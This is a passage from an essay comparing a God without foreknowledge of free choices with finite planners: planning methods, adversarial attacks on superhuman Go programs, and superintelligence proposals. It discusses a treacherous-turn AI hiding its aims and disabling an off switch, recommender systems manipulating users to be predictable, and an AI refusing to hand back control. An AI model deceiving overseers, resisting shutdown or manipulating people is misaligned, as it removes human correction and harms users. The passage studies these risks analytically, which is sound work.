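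A Thomist can reply that God's causing Anna to answer is part of the same event as her answering, not a separate, earlier push outside her control. But if God governs what Anna does, it must be up to him whether he causes her to answer or to refuse, so God and Anna would each have to settle completely whether she answers. *W. Matthews Grant, Free Will and God's Universal Causality* (2020), a review of Grant's book, argues that no event can have two causes that each bring about the whole of it. Unless Thomists can answer this objection, their account preserves voluntary action and God's guarantee, but not freedom as libertarians understand it.

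Thomists also need a different explanation of evil. Ron Highfield, whom Grössl quotes, argues that if God can turn a corrupt will toward good without violating its freedom, he can direct people's wills in every other case too. God could then have moved the guards to freely spare Zosia, so their freedom does not explain why he let them blind her. Grant accepts that he needs another explanation of moral evil and tries to give one without the usual appeal to free will.

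## Planning when not every case can be worked out

Boyd's God never runs short of attention, however many responses he has to consider, but people and machines do. If each of the roughly eight billion people alive makes a single yes-or-no choice, the number of possible combined outcomes is about 10 to the power 2.4 billion. Printing that number at 3,000 digits a page would take about 800,000 pages, while the estimated number of chess positions has only 45 digits. Nobody could build a table with a reply for each outcome, because the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms.

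### Making the problem smaller

A planner can sometimes deal with each person separately. A caller with twenty relatives who visits whoever doesn't answer needs only two rules for each relative, or forty in all, as long as no visit interferes with another. Two rules for each of eight billion people come to sixteen billion, which a computer can easily store. The combinations matter again when the planner's responses compete. If the caller has time for only three visits, whether to visit Anna depends on who else didn't answer.

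Grouping situations also helps. A vaccine maker needs to know how many people will accept the vaccine, not which ones, which reduces the possible outcomes to eight billion and one. If the maker ships the vaccine in batches of a million doses, only about 8,000 cases are left.

Grouping situations is safe if one response gives a good enough result in all of them. Kalmár's rule for games, which depends only on the current position, is safe because two games that reach the same position have the same possible continuations. Everyday groupings are less reliable. Anna's caller treats all unanswered calls alike, and a visit works if she was asleep, in the garden or in a bad mood, but not if she has gone away for the week. To be safe, the caller would have to split the group, perhaps by asking a neighbour whether her car is there.

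A planner can also put off most of the work, because only one of the possible outcomes will happen. Chess programs work this way, improvising throughout the game as Geach's chess master never does. A program examines some of the ways the game could continue, estimates how good the resulting positions are, plays a move, and starts again after the opponent's reply. This avoids a great deal of calculation, but it may become clear too late that an earlier move has left the program without a good reply.

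### Planning for sets of responses

Computer scientists who study *contingent planning* look for plans that work even when the planner does not know exactly what the situation is or what an action will lead to. The method runs as follows:

1. List the situations that might be the actual one.
2. For each available action, work out every situation it could lead to.
3. For each thing the planner might then observe, keep only the situations that fit the observation.
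4. Repeat this for each remaining set, until every branch of the plan ends in success.

Suppose Anna is either at home or at a friend's house, and the caller has time to knock on only one door. Either could be the wrong one. But if Anna always takes her car when she goes out, the caller can drive past her house first, knock if the car is there, and otherwise go on to the friend's. This plan works in both cases, so the caller doesn't need to know beforehand where Anna is.

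The sets can become very large, so planning programs usually describe them ("every situation in which the car is gone") instead of listing their members. Often no plan succeeds in every case. A planner with some idea of the probabilities can then use a *robust Markov decision process*.

An ordinary Markov decision process describes a problem by its situations, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads to each next situation. In the robust version, the planner knows only that the true probabilities *p* lie somewhere in a set *P*(*s*, *a*), which depends on the situation *s* and the action *a*. Let *V*(*s*) be the chance of success that the planner can count on from *s*. It is 1 at the goal and 0 after a final failure. Everywhere else,

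*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of min over *p* in *P*(*s*, *a*) of Σ *p*(*s′*)*V*(*s′*),

where *s′* runs over the possible next situations. In words, the planner assumes the least favourable probabilities for each action and then takes the action that does best on that assumption. If there is a deadline, the planner can start from the final situations and work backwards, as in the small game with Anna and the cousin.

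For example, the caller might have time to ask only one person to take Anna the news. The probability that the cousin would agree is between 0.5 and 0.9, and the probability that a neighbour would agree is between 0.6 and 0.7. Someone who used the midpoints would ask the cousin (0.7 against 0.65). A robust planner would ask the neighbour, because the neighbour's probability is at least 0.6 and the cousin's could be as low as 0.5.

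The result depends on how wide the sets are. If each set contains a single *p*, this is ordinary planning with known probabilities. If each contains every probability from 0 to 1, inclusive, then *V*(*s*) is 1 only where the planner has a winning strategy. The method doesn't determine how wide the sets should be, so the planner still has to judge how far to trust the forecasts.

The calculation can also underestimate the chance of success, because it usually picks the worst probabilities separately at each step. Suppose a friend wants to hand Anna a parcel at home on Monday and decorate her house while she is out on Tuesday. The probability that she is at home is the same on both days, either 0.2 or 0.8, but the friend doesn't know which. Either way, the chance that she is in on Monday and out on Tuesday is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The step-by-step calculation assumes that she is rarely at home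 on Monday and usually at home on Tuesday, which gives 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

### Changing course in time

Planners speak of *deep uncertainty* when they cannot agree on the probabilities, or do not trust any they have. One common approach is to simulate a plan in thousands of possible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. Planners then choose a measurement that would give early warning of those conditions, decide what reading will trigger a change of course, and prepare the next step. London's flood planners, for example, monitor sea level, among other things, and use the readings to decide when to raise walls or replace the Thames Barrier.

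A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. Suppose a barrier can cope with a sea-level rise of 50 cm, a replacement takes 15 years to build, and the sea is rising by 1 cm a year. Work must start when the rise reaches 35 cm. If the sea then begins to rise by 2 cm a year, it reaches 50 cm seven and a half years before the new barrier is ready. People can change their behaviour much faster than the sea can rise. Frightened depositors can empty a bank in a day or two, so anyone planning for a bank run must have the money ready before the trigger is reached.

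### Three plans and three ways of choosing

When no plan is best in every case, the choice depends on the rule the planner uses. Suppose a town expects a flood. After a warning, the residents may leave at once, leave when the water rises, or refuse to leave. The town can provide buses for everyone (plan X), send boats from house to house (plan Y), or pay for some of each (plan Z). The numbers in the table are scores out of 10 for how well things turn out. The expected values assume probabilities of 0.45 for leaving at once, 0.45 for waiting, and 0.10 for refusing.

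| Plan | Leave at once | Wait, then leave | Refuse | Worst result | Largest regret | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9.0 |
| Y | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6.0 |
| Z | 9 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 7.7 |

A planner who wants the best worst case picks Y, which never scores below 6, and one who goes by expected value picks X. *Regret* is the gap between a plan's score and the best score any plan gets against the same response. If the residents refuse to leave, Y scores best and X scores 6 less, so X's regret is 6. A planner who wants to keep the largest regret as small as possible picks Z.

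The planners may disagree only about how likely a refusal is. If the other two responses are equally likely, X has the highest expected value when the probability of refusal is below about 29%. Z is best between 29% and 67%, and Y is best above that. A town that has no idea how likely a refusal is has good reason to consider Z, which does tolerably well against every response.

However, a planner who goes by regret may switch between two existing plans when a third is added, even if no rule would choose the new one. Suppose the town could also adopt a plan W that scores 14 if people wait and then leave, and 0 otherwise. None of the three rules would choose W, but it raises the best possible score for that response from 10 to 14. The largest regret becomes 6 for X, 8 for Y and 7 for Z, so the planner switches from Z to X.

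The town could instead decide what score would be good enough. If that is 5, both Y and Z succeed whatever the residents do. If it is 6, only Y does, and if it is 7, no plan can guarantee success. This approach comes closest to Boyd's promise that God will always have a good enough response.

### The response nobody listed

Suppose the residents leave at once, but many turn back to fetch relatives and block the only road into town. The buses can't get out, and the boats are on trailers behind the traffic. The table has no column for this. Y's score of 6 was the worst result only among the responses the planners had thought of, and the three probabilities added up to 1, which left no probability for any other response.

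The planners could add a column headed "something else" to allow for cases they haven't worked out, but it would not help them choose a plan, because they would not know what scores to put in it. If they enter 0 for every plan, all three plans have the same worst case, so the worst-case rule no longer favours any of them. The regrets in the new column are all 0, and the expected values all shrink in the same proportion, so the regret and expected-value rules choose the same plans as before.

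They could also add a catch-all instruction, such as "if anything else happens, stop and wait for orders". The plan would then have a response to everything, but no response is good in every unforeseen case. Stopping to wait for orders would be disastrous if the water were rising quickly. Some catch-all responses are still better than others. Spare money and vehicles are useful in many kinds of trouble, and a step that the town can reverse does less harm if it turns out to be a mistake.

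A catch-all also does nothing when an unlisted case looks like a listed one. Suppose a houseguest picks up Anna's phone and, as a joke, lets the caller think she is Anna. The caller gives the houseguest the news, thinks the job is done, and never makes the visit that would have saved the plan.

Boyd's God cannot be surprised in this way, because he has always known everything that might happen. Chess players are also protected in one respect, because the rules fix which moves are legal. Ordinary life has no fixed list of options, and people often invent new things to do. Games are therefore an easy test for a finite planner, but even the strongest game-playing programs cannot counter some lines of play.

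### Winning at chess from a losing position

A chess player who starts the game a knight or a rook down is almost certainly in a losing position, but chess programs now regularly beat masters and grandmasters from such positions.

Leela Chess Zero is a free neural-network chess program with special versions for playing at a handicap. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) describes how quickly these versions improved. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara, given an extra knight, won six and lost two of ten fast games against an early version. That December, Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's, won one game, lost six and drew seven against a version with a network trained for such games. That network had already won 14 of 18 somewhat slower games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, according to *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (Leela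 Chess Zero, 2024).

Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, did no better. He lost a blitz match 14 to 2 despite starting with an extra knight, Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. He then lost another 9.5 to 4.5 with an extra rook, although he also moved first in eight of the fourteen games.

More time helps the human player. In January 2025, Joel Benjamin, a former US champion, played the chess program Leela with an extra knight and an hour for each game, plus 30 seconds a move. He won two games, lost one and drew five. In Jerusalem that November, 17 players rated from 1900 to 2463 had an extra rook and 90 minutes each, with prize money for wins and draws. On average, they were club players and lesser masters. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that the program still won 18 of the 31 games, drew 8 and lost 5.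 Its performance rating was 2321, compared with 2909 in earlier blitz games at the same handicap against members of the world's top 50.

In a later test, Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight. The organisers offered $300 to the first titled player to beat it over 30 consecutive blitz games. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds, but only Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, by 20 to 14. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that beating the program took more than 70 moves on average, because it often closed up the position until its opponent could see no way through.

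None of these opponents was certain to lose, since each could in principle have forced a win from the first move. Leela can't choose between moves by their worst case, because every move loses against perfect play, so it has to choose moves that people are likely to answer badly. In Jerusalem it kept the board so complicated that its opponents eventually overlooked something, and nobody beat it with an accuracy score below 97%. Its success depends on predicting human mistakes, as Fischer's would have against Geach, and those predictions become less reliable when people have more time to think.

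The winners in Jerusalem found ways to simplify the game. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human Go player, did the same in July 2026 in three games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. In Go, two players place stones on a board to surround territory, and Shin started each game two stones ahead, worth about 17 points. He lost the first game badly. In the second, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he chose an opening that quickly used up space on the board and left the program less room to catch up. He won by 4.5 points. He won the deciding game by 11.5 points, again by avoiding fights, as the Korean newspaper 서울신문 reported in *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026).

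The conditions favoured Shin, who had five hours for each game while KataGo had 20 seconds for each move. Even so, his method makes sense for any finite planner with a lead, who benefits from reducing the number of situations that can still arise. A planner who is behind needs a complicated position in which the other side can go wrong.

### The weak spot in superhuman Go programs

Shin needed a head start to beat KataGo, but far weaker players have beaten it without one. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to defeat KataGo. The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

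The adversary won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo that examined 4,096 positions before each move, even though it played Go very poorly and lost to human amateurs. It won by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones around a smaller group, and then surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo did not detect the danger to the ring until it was too late. The attack could still work when KataGo examined ten million positions a move. One of the researchers, an experienced Go player, learned to carry it out without a computer's help and beat several other superhuman programs.

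Every move the adversary played was an ordinary legal one, so KataGo's designers had not forgotten to list any of them. KataGo went wrong in how it grouped positions. It treated rings that its opponent could capture like groups that were safe, much as Anna's caller mistook a houseguest for Anna. KataGo had learned by playing against copies of itself, which made the same mistake and so never exploited it.

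The obvious remedy is to show the program what it has missed. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Practice positions.** KataGo's developer had added hand-made examples of the attack to its training. The trained program never lost to the original adversary. But after further training, the adversary won 92% of games with a slight variation on its old strategy, and this took only 8% as much computing as the defence had. Another adversary found a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones.
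- **Repeated attack and defence.** The researchers trained an adversary and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary still won 42% of games when the defender examined 65,536 positions a move.
- **A different kind of network.** The researchers built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a network that processes the board differently from KataGo's. It lost 78% of its games to an adversary that used another version of the ring attack.

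The defences gave some protection. One new adversary beat the nine-round defender in 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions a move, but in only 4% when it examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any particular attack takes little computation, provided the attacker does not adapt. But while a person who has understood one ring attack can easily deal with the others, each new variation was almost a new problem for the programs. The researchers suggest training against a much wider range of attacks, or letting the program keep learning while people attack it.

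KataGo only approximates a winning strategy, though very well, so an opponent who can study the program may find positions where the approximation fails. Ordinary opponents rarely lead it into such positions, so its results against them are little guide to how it would do against an opponent who has studied it.

A finite planner may also lose responses when it needs them. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested programs that had learned small games, mostly simplified forms of poker, by playing against themselves. An adversary then took away some of their moves. In the main family of poker games, the adversary's advantage over random removal grew with the game's complexity, from 2.2 times in a game with 50 situations to 4.8 times in one with 5,531. The programs did not recover with further training. The paper recommends protecting a program's choices at the important decisions it reaches most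 often, because having many moves overall gives little protection if an adversary can remove the few that matter.

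## A superintelligence that leaves human choices unfixed

A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people in almost every field, would still be a finite planner. Several writers have nevertheless imagined one that ensures good outcomes while people keep making their own choices.

### Proposals for a planner in the background

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, strong enough to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, suggests that the machine might be almost undetectable in daily life. It would enforce a few background conditions, such as security, while the inhabitants or their representatives decided its goals.

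In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a more elaborate scheme. An AI would work out what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster and had "grown up farther together", and would act where those wishes agree. Where humanity's future depends on decisions the AI cannot predict, it should leave the options open and wait. The proposal does not depend on libertarian freedom, because the AI should wait whether the uncertainty comes from quantum chance, an unknown cause or a calculation that would take too long.

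In a later essay, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky pictures a good superintelligence that would improve the rules the world runs on and then stay out of sight, "silent as the laws of Nature once were". He says this would no more be a God ruling over everyone than the present fact that people age and die is a malevolent God. He says programmers should not build this picture into an AI, because it is only his own guess about what humanity would choose.

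Other researchers start from what people want now. In the assistance games that the computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues study, a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences but has to learn them from the person. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) objects that an AI can serve people's intentions faithfully and still leave them with fewer options in the long run, because its actions also shape their later intentions. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) therefore recommends aiming for a waystation with very little risk of catastrophe and a wide variety of futures still open. The destination can stay undecided, much as a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life can still get a good education.

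Some of these writers themselves compare a superintelligence with God. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarises twelve futures from a book by the physicist Max Tegmark. In one, a "Protector God" makes people happy by intervening only in ways that preserve their feeling of control, and hides so well that many doubt it exists. In another, a "Gatekeeper" interferes only as much as necessary to stop anyone building a second superintelligence. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, argues that philosophers of religion have a head start in thinking about such powerful agents. Luck's model is an all-knowing, all-powerful God. Comparing the AI with Boyd's God, who does not know what people will freely choose, goes a step beyond these writers, and the comparison fails in several places.

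### What Boyd's God has and an AI lacks

Boyd's God has always known everything that might happen, but an AI would have to search for the possibilities. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* points out that the number of possibilities grows exponentially when an AI tries to work out how its actions will affect people's agency in the long term. Yudkowsky says that when matters become too chaotic to predict, a young AI should not guess, but should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way. This is good advice in a laboratory, but shutting down could be dangerous once a society depends on the AI to prevent wars.

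An AI also starts in the middle of the game. Boyd's best reply to the problem of unanswerable situations was that God could have chosen a world without them before creating anything. When an AI arrives, people already have weapons, grudges and settled characters, and there may be no winning strategy from there. It could try to reach a safer position first, but the attempt may be the most dangerous part. Bostrom warns that it is risky for one group to try to create a singleton by force while its opponents still have significant power. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey of proposals for life once AI matches human abilities, finds that they tend to describe the outcome and skip the dangerous period before it.

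The most serious difference is that God is good by definition in this debate, whereas an AI has whatever goals its makers managed to give it. Yudkowsky objects to giving an AI a short list of moral principles, because people have hundreds of drives and the AI would disregard whatever the list left out. It might protect everyone from harm but take away their liberty.

A winning strategy succeeds against every pattern of human choices, including every attempt to stop it, so if its goal is wrong, the wrong result is certain. When a single country goes bad, its people can emigrate, its rivals can overtake it, and better-run neighbours can inspire reform. Bostrom notes that none of this would help in a bad singleton.

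An off switch is the obvious remedy, but if people can use it at any time, even a perfectly good AI cannot be sure of success, because they might switch it off and then destroy themselves. In the earlier notation, *F* would contain a history outside *E*.

People may still be much safer with the switch. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the AI's goals are disastrously wrong, and that otherwise it would prevent every catastrophe. Without a switch, the risk of disaster is 5%. Now suppose that people with a switch would stop a bad AI nine times in ten, but would also have a 1% chance of switching off a good one, which would leave a 10% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is then 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.6%.

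That gain disappears if a bad AI can disable the switch or hide its aims. Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well only until it is strong enough not to need to. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher compares this idea with sceptical theism, the view that humans cannot tell whether God has good reasons for allowing evils. He argues that accepting either idea greatly limits what a person can claim to know. If good behaviour is no evidence of good aims, people cannot tell from an AI's behaviour when to use the switch.

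### Forecasting choices that nothing fixes

Even an unlimited mind could not deduce a libertarian free choice from what comes before it, but a forecast can be accurate without being infallible. If people mostly act from habit, or if libertarians are wrong and earlier causes determine what people do, an AI might predict nearly all their choices without causing any of them.

Researchers already train language models to predict human choices. The makers of one such model, Centaur, trained it on 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people made in 160 psychology experiments. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) compares Centaur with several other models.

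Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained a model called Chiron on questionnaires, personal writing and the published results of experiments. To test it on individuals, the researchers gave it part of a person's record and asked it to predict answers they had held back. For example, it might be given someone's views on family and work and have to predict how justifiable that person considers cheating on taxes. Chiron's average accuracy was 0.504 out of 1 across about 30,800 decisions in 29 areas of behaviour, while the leading general-purpose models scored between 0.393 and 0.418.

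Chiron did better with groups. Ye and colleagues used it to simulate participants in 15 experiments that were not in its training data. It correctly predicted the direction of an effect in 90.5% of cases. Its estimates of effect size were off by 0.224 standard deviations on average, compared with at least 1.254 for the general-purpose models, which tend to make simulated people too much alike. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of tests for models of this kind, also separates predicting what one person will do from predicting how a population's answers will be distributed. Boyd relied on the same distinction when he said that God could foresee how many people would love him but not which ones.

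Most of Chiron's predictions are about how people answer questions, so its scores are weak evidence of how well it would predict what people do when their lives are at stake. A superintelligence would presumably forecast much better, but it still would not have foreknowledge. If it were right about each choice 99.9% of the time and its errors were independent, its chance of getting 10,000 choices in a row right would be about 1 in 22,000. It might predict every election correctly and still be unable to predict the full course of the country's history.

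Good forecasts would help with preparations that cannot wait, such as the shelter on the mountain path, but they would not turn a plan that people can defeat into a winning strategy.

### The gain from making people predictable

A planner who relies on forecasts can improve its results by changing the people it forecasts. Suppose the traveller takes the left path with probability *p*, and the planner must build its one shelter beforehand. It builds on the likelier side, so it succeeds with probability

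max(*p*, 1 − *p*).

The planner's chance of success is lowest, at 0.5, when she is equally likely to go either way, and it approaches 1 as her choice becomes one-sided. If *p* is 0.6, the planner might spend the weeks before her journey telling her stories about accidents on the right-hand path. If *p* then rises to 0.95, the planner's chance of success also rises to 0.95. Making her 95% likely to go right would have raised it just as much.

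*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes the same incentive in a program scored on how accurately it predicts what users will click. The program can raise its score by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. The paper tests which programs do the latter by having them make a series of predictions. If a program predicts more than 0.5 for one target, the next target varies less and is easier to predict. A program fails if it distorts the earlier prediction to gain this advantage.

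*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) suggests that a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, which would give the program an incentive to make users more emotional. Designers can try to remove the incentive to influence one thing, such as opinions, but this may achieve little if the program can get the same result by influencing something closely related.

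A system that optimises for success over a long period can have more opportunities to manipulate people, according to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023). Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, say that such a system has a direct incentive to shift users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. They propose estimating in advance how a recommender would change users' preferences, and penalising it for going beyond "safe shifts", such as the changes that would have happened without it. In simulations, a model trained on past interactions gave good estimates of how users would respond to new recommenders.

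This line would be much harder to draw for an AI that watched over a whole society, because after a generation nobody would know what people were like without it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) stresses that people both respond to AI and develop in a world that contains it. For instance, researchers are building careers in fields whose tools are changing faster than the researchers' training. Measurements of what people and AI produce together do not show how this affects people's learning.

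Much simpler systems already have some of this influence. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that advertising and social media algorithms can affect people's thought and behaviour without their noticing, and that they have little power over the algorithms. This supports the worry about unaccountable influence, but it is weaker evidence that present systems make people more predictable, which would need to be measured separately.

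A planner with a winning strategy has less to gain from changing people. If it can wait and build the shelter wherever the traveller goes, it succeeds whatever *p* is. A planner has the most to gain from changing people when it must commit early, or when keeping a response ready for every choice takes a lot of resources. So designers who want an AI to leave people alone have a reason to give it spare resources and goals loose enough to meet without knowing what anyone will do.

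### Preventing catastrophe without choosing the government

Suppose a country asks an AI to prevent one irreversible catastrophe, an engineered plague that would kill everyone, and to leave the form of government to the citizens. The AI controls every machine that can make the necessary genetic material and blocks them all from making it, whether the citizens set up a monarchy, a republic or a council chosen by lot. As long as no other such machines exist, someone can still decide to make the plague but cannot carry out the decision. The plague is therefore impossible whatever the citizens choose, and the AI does not need to forecast their votes.

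In practice, somebody might build a machine that the AI does not control. If the chance of this leading to catastrophe is 0.1% each year, the risk is about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. The AI could reduce the risk by inspecting every workshop, but then it would be watching everybody, and getting closer to certainty that no catastrophe will happen would require more intrusion.

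The citizens might also vote to take the machines away from the AI. If it gives them up, its guarantee ends. If it refuses, the citizens are free to choose any government except one that removes this safeguard. The AI could agree to give up the machines only if a second vote ten years later confirmed the decision. This would protect the citizens from a decision made in panic, but the guarantee would still end if they voted the same way twice.

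It is also unclear what counts as an irreversible catastrophe. A party might win an election, then abolish elections and watch everyone so closely that nobody could ever restore democracy. Bostrom thinks that surveillance and mind control could make a singleton permanently stable. If the AI must prevent such a regime, it has to forbid some forms of government. Otherwise, it may end up protecting a population from plague through centuries of tyranny. Forethought's wish to keep many futures open seems to favour prevention.

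A narrower rule would protect only the right to leave. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* says that liberal visions of the future rely on exit rights to stop anyone from trapping others in their utopia. It also notes that people need somewhere to go, and that whatever power enforces the right must be one that nobody can leave. Even this rule excludes governments that depend on closed borders. The AI therefore cannot be completely neutral about government, though it can keep its list of prohibitions short and publish it beforehand.

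Limits on consequences could also secure other ends, such as a reserve of food or a ban on certain weapons. They could not secure a constitution that citizens freely accept as just, or trust between former enemies, because consent is part of those ends. The AI could guarantee an honest ballot on the constitution, but not how people vote. It could also secure only part of what people need to have real authority over an AI, which *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* says includes skills, information and mental engagement. The AI could supply the information and leave important decisions to people, but they would have to keep up the skills themselves.

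The AI could leave government to the citizens only if it were forbidden to influence their votes, even to make its own task easier. It would also have to be forbidden to widen the definition of catastrophe on its own, since almost any bad law might eventually contribute to a disaster. Yudkowsky suggests that the AI should need less agreement among people to prevent something than to steer humanity toward a particular future. He later treated this useful asymmetry as one possible rule for a good society, not as part of the AI's starting design.

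The superintelligence also must not make up for people's choices. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that wants a man to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that he will earn $999,750 and gives him the missing $250. He earned nearly all the money, but he would have ended up with the same amount if he had done nothing, because the AI would have foreseen this and given him the whole million. An AI that gave him a million and left him alone would have helped him more and interfered less, because every dollar he earned would have added to the million.

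Yudkowsky concludes that the least harmful kind of help may be a world with improved rules, stable and simple enough for people to understand and use. This is close to the Kantian demand for predictable consequences that Grössl describes. A rule that machines always refuse to make a plague is stable and simple in this way. Tegmark's Protector God does not meet Yudkowsky's standard, because it preserves only the feeling of control, and Yudkowsky says that people want to actually steer their own lives.

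### Whether the guarantee is a form of rule

Some critics think that people who live under such a guarantee are not free, however rarely the AI acts. Luck sets out an argument by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who relies on Philip Pettit's account of freedom. On this account, people are dominated if someone can interfere in their choices and they cannot control the interference. A slave is therefore dominated even if the owner never gives orders. Citizens can avoid domination by their government because they can overthrow it as a last resort. Sparrow doubts that anyone could overthrow a superintelligence, so he thinks even a friendly one would dominate everybody.

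The economist Robin Hanson raises a different objection in the comments on *What I Think, If Not Why*. He argues that wanting an AI to carry out humanity's considered wishes is still wanting something in particular, and that many people would see the attempt to build it as an act of war against them. Yudkowsky replies that someone who offers to divide a pie fairly is not on the same moral level as someone who seizes all of it, even though both are doing what they value. This answers the charge of selfishness, but not the objection of people who never agreed to let anyone divide the pie.

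Luck accepts that a superintelligence would dominate people but denies that this must be bad. If it were, Luck argues, people should also hope that God does not exist, since God could interfere with them too. Luck then describes two futures in which new technology has corrupted humanity, which plans to attack any civilisation that might threaten its comforts. In one, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI stops the attack. Luck prefers the second future and concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as they can have while the AI can still interfere when that is right.

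The example shows that preventing an atrocity can be worth some loss of freedom. But it assumes that the AI judges correctly, and people living under a real superintelligence would most need to find out whether it does. Luck, too, is not particularly confident that a real one would be the right kind of agent.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky think that people could govern themselves under such an arrangement. Bostrom allows that the inhabitants might set the singleton's goals. Yudkowsky says an advantage of his proposal is that humanity never hands its destiny to an "external god", because the AI acts on humanity's own wishes. He also expects direct votes to count for more as people become wiser. However, the AI acts on its forecast of what people *would* wish, and until they are wise enough, that forecast can override an actual vote if the AI predicts that the voters would later be horrified by it.

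Pettit's test for domination is whether people control the AI's power to interfere. If the citizens can take the machines back, the AI need not dominate them, but it cannot be sure of preventing the plague. Citizens who cannot take them back do not govern themselves in that one matter, even if they are free to decide everything else. Many democracies already have something in between, a constitution that only a supermajority can change.
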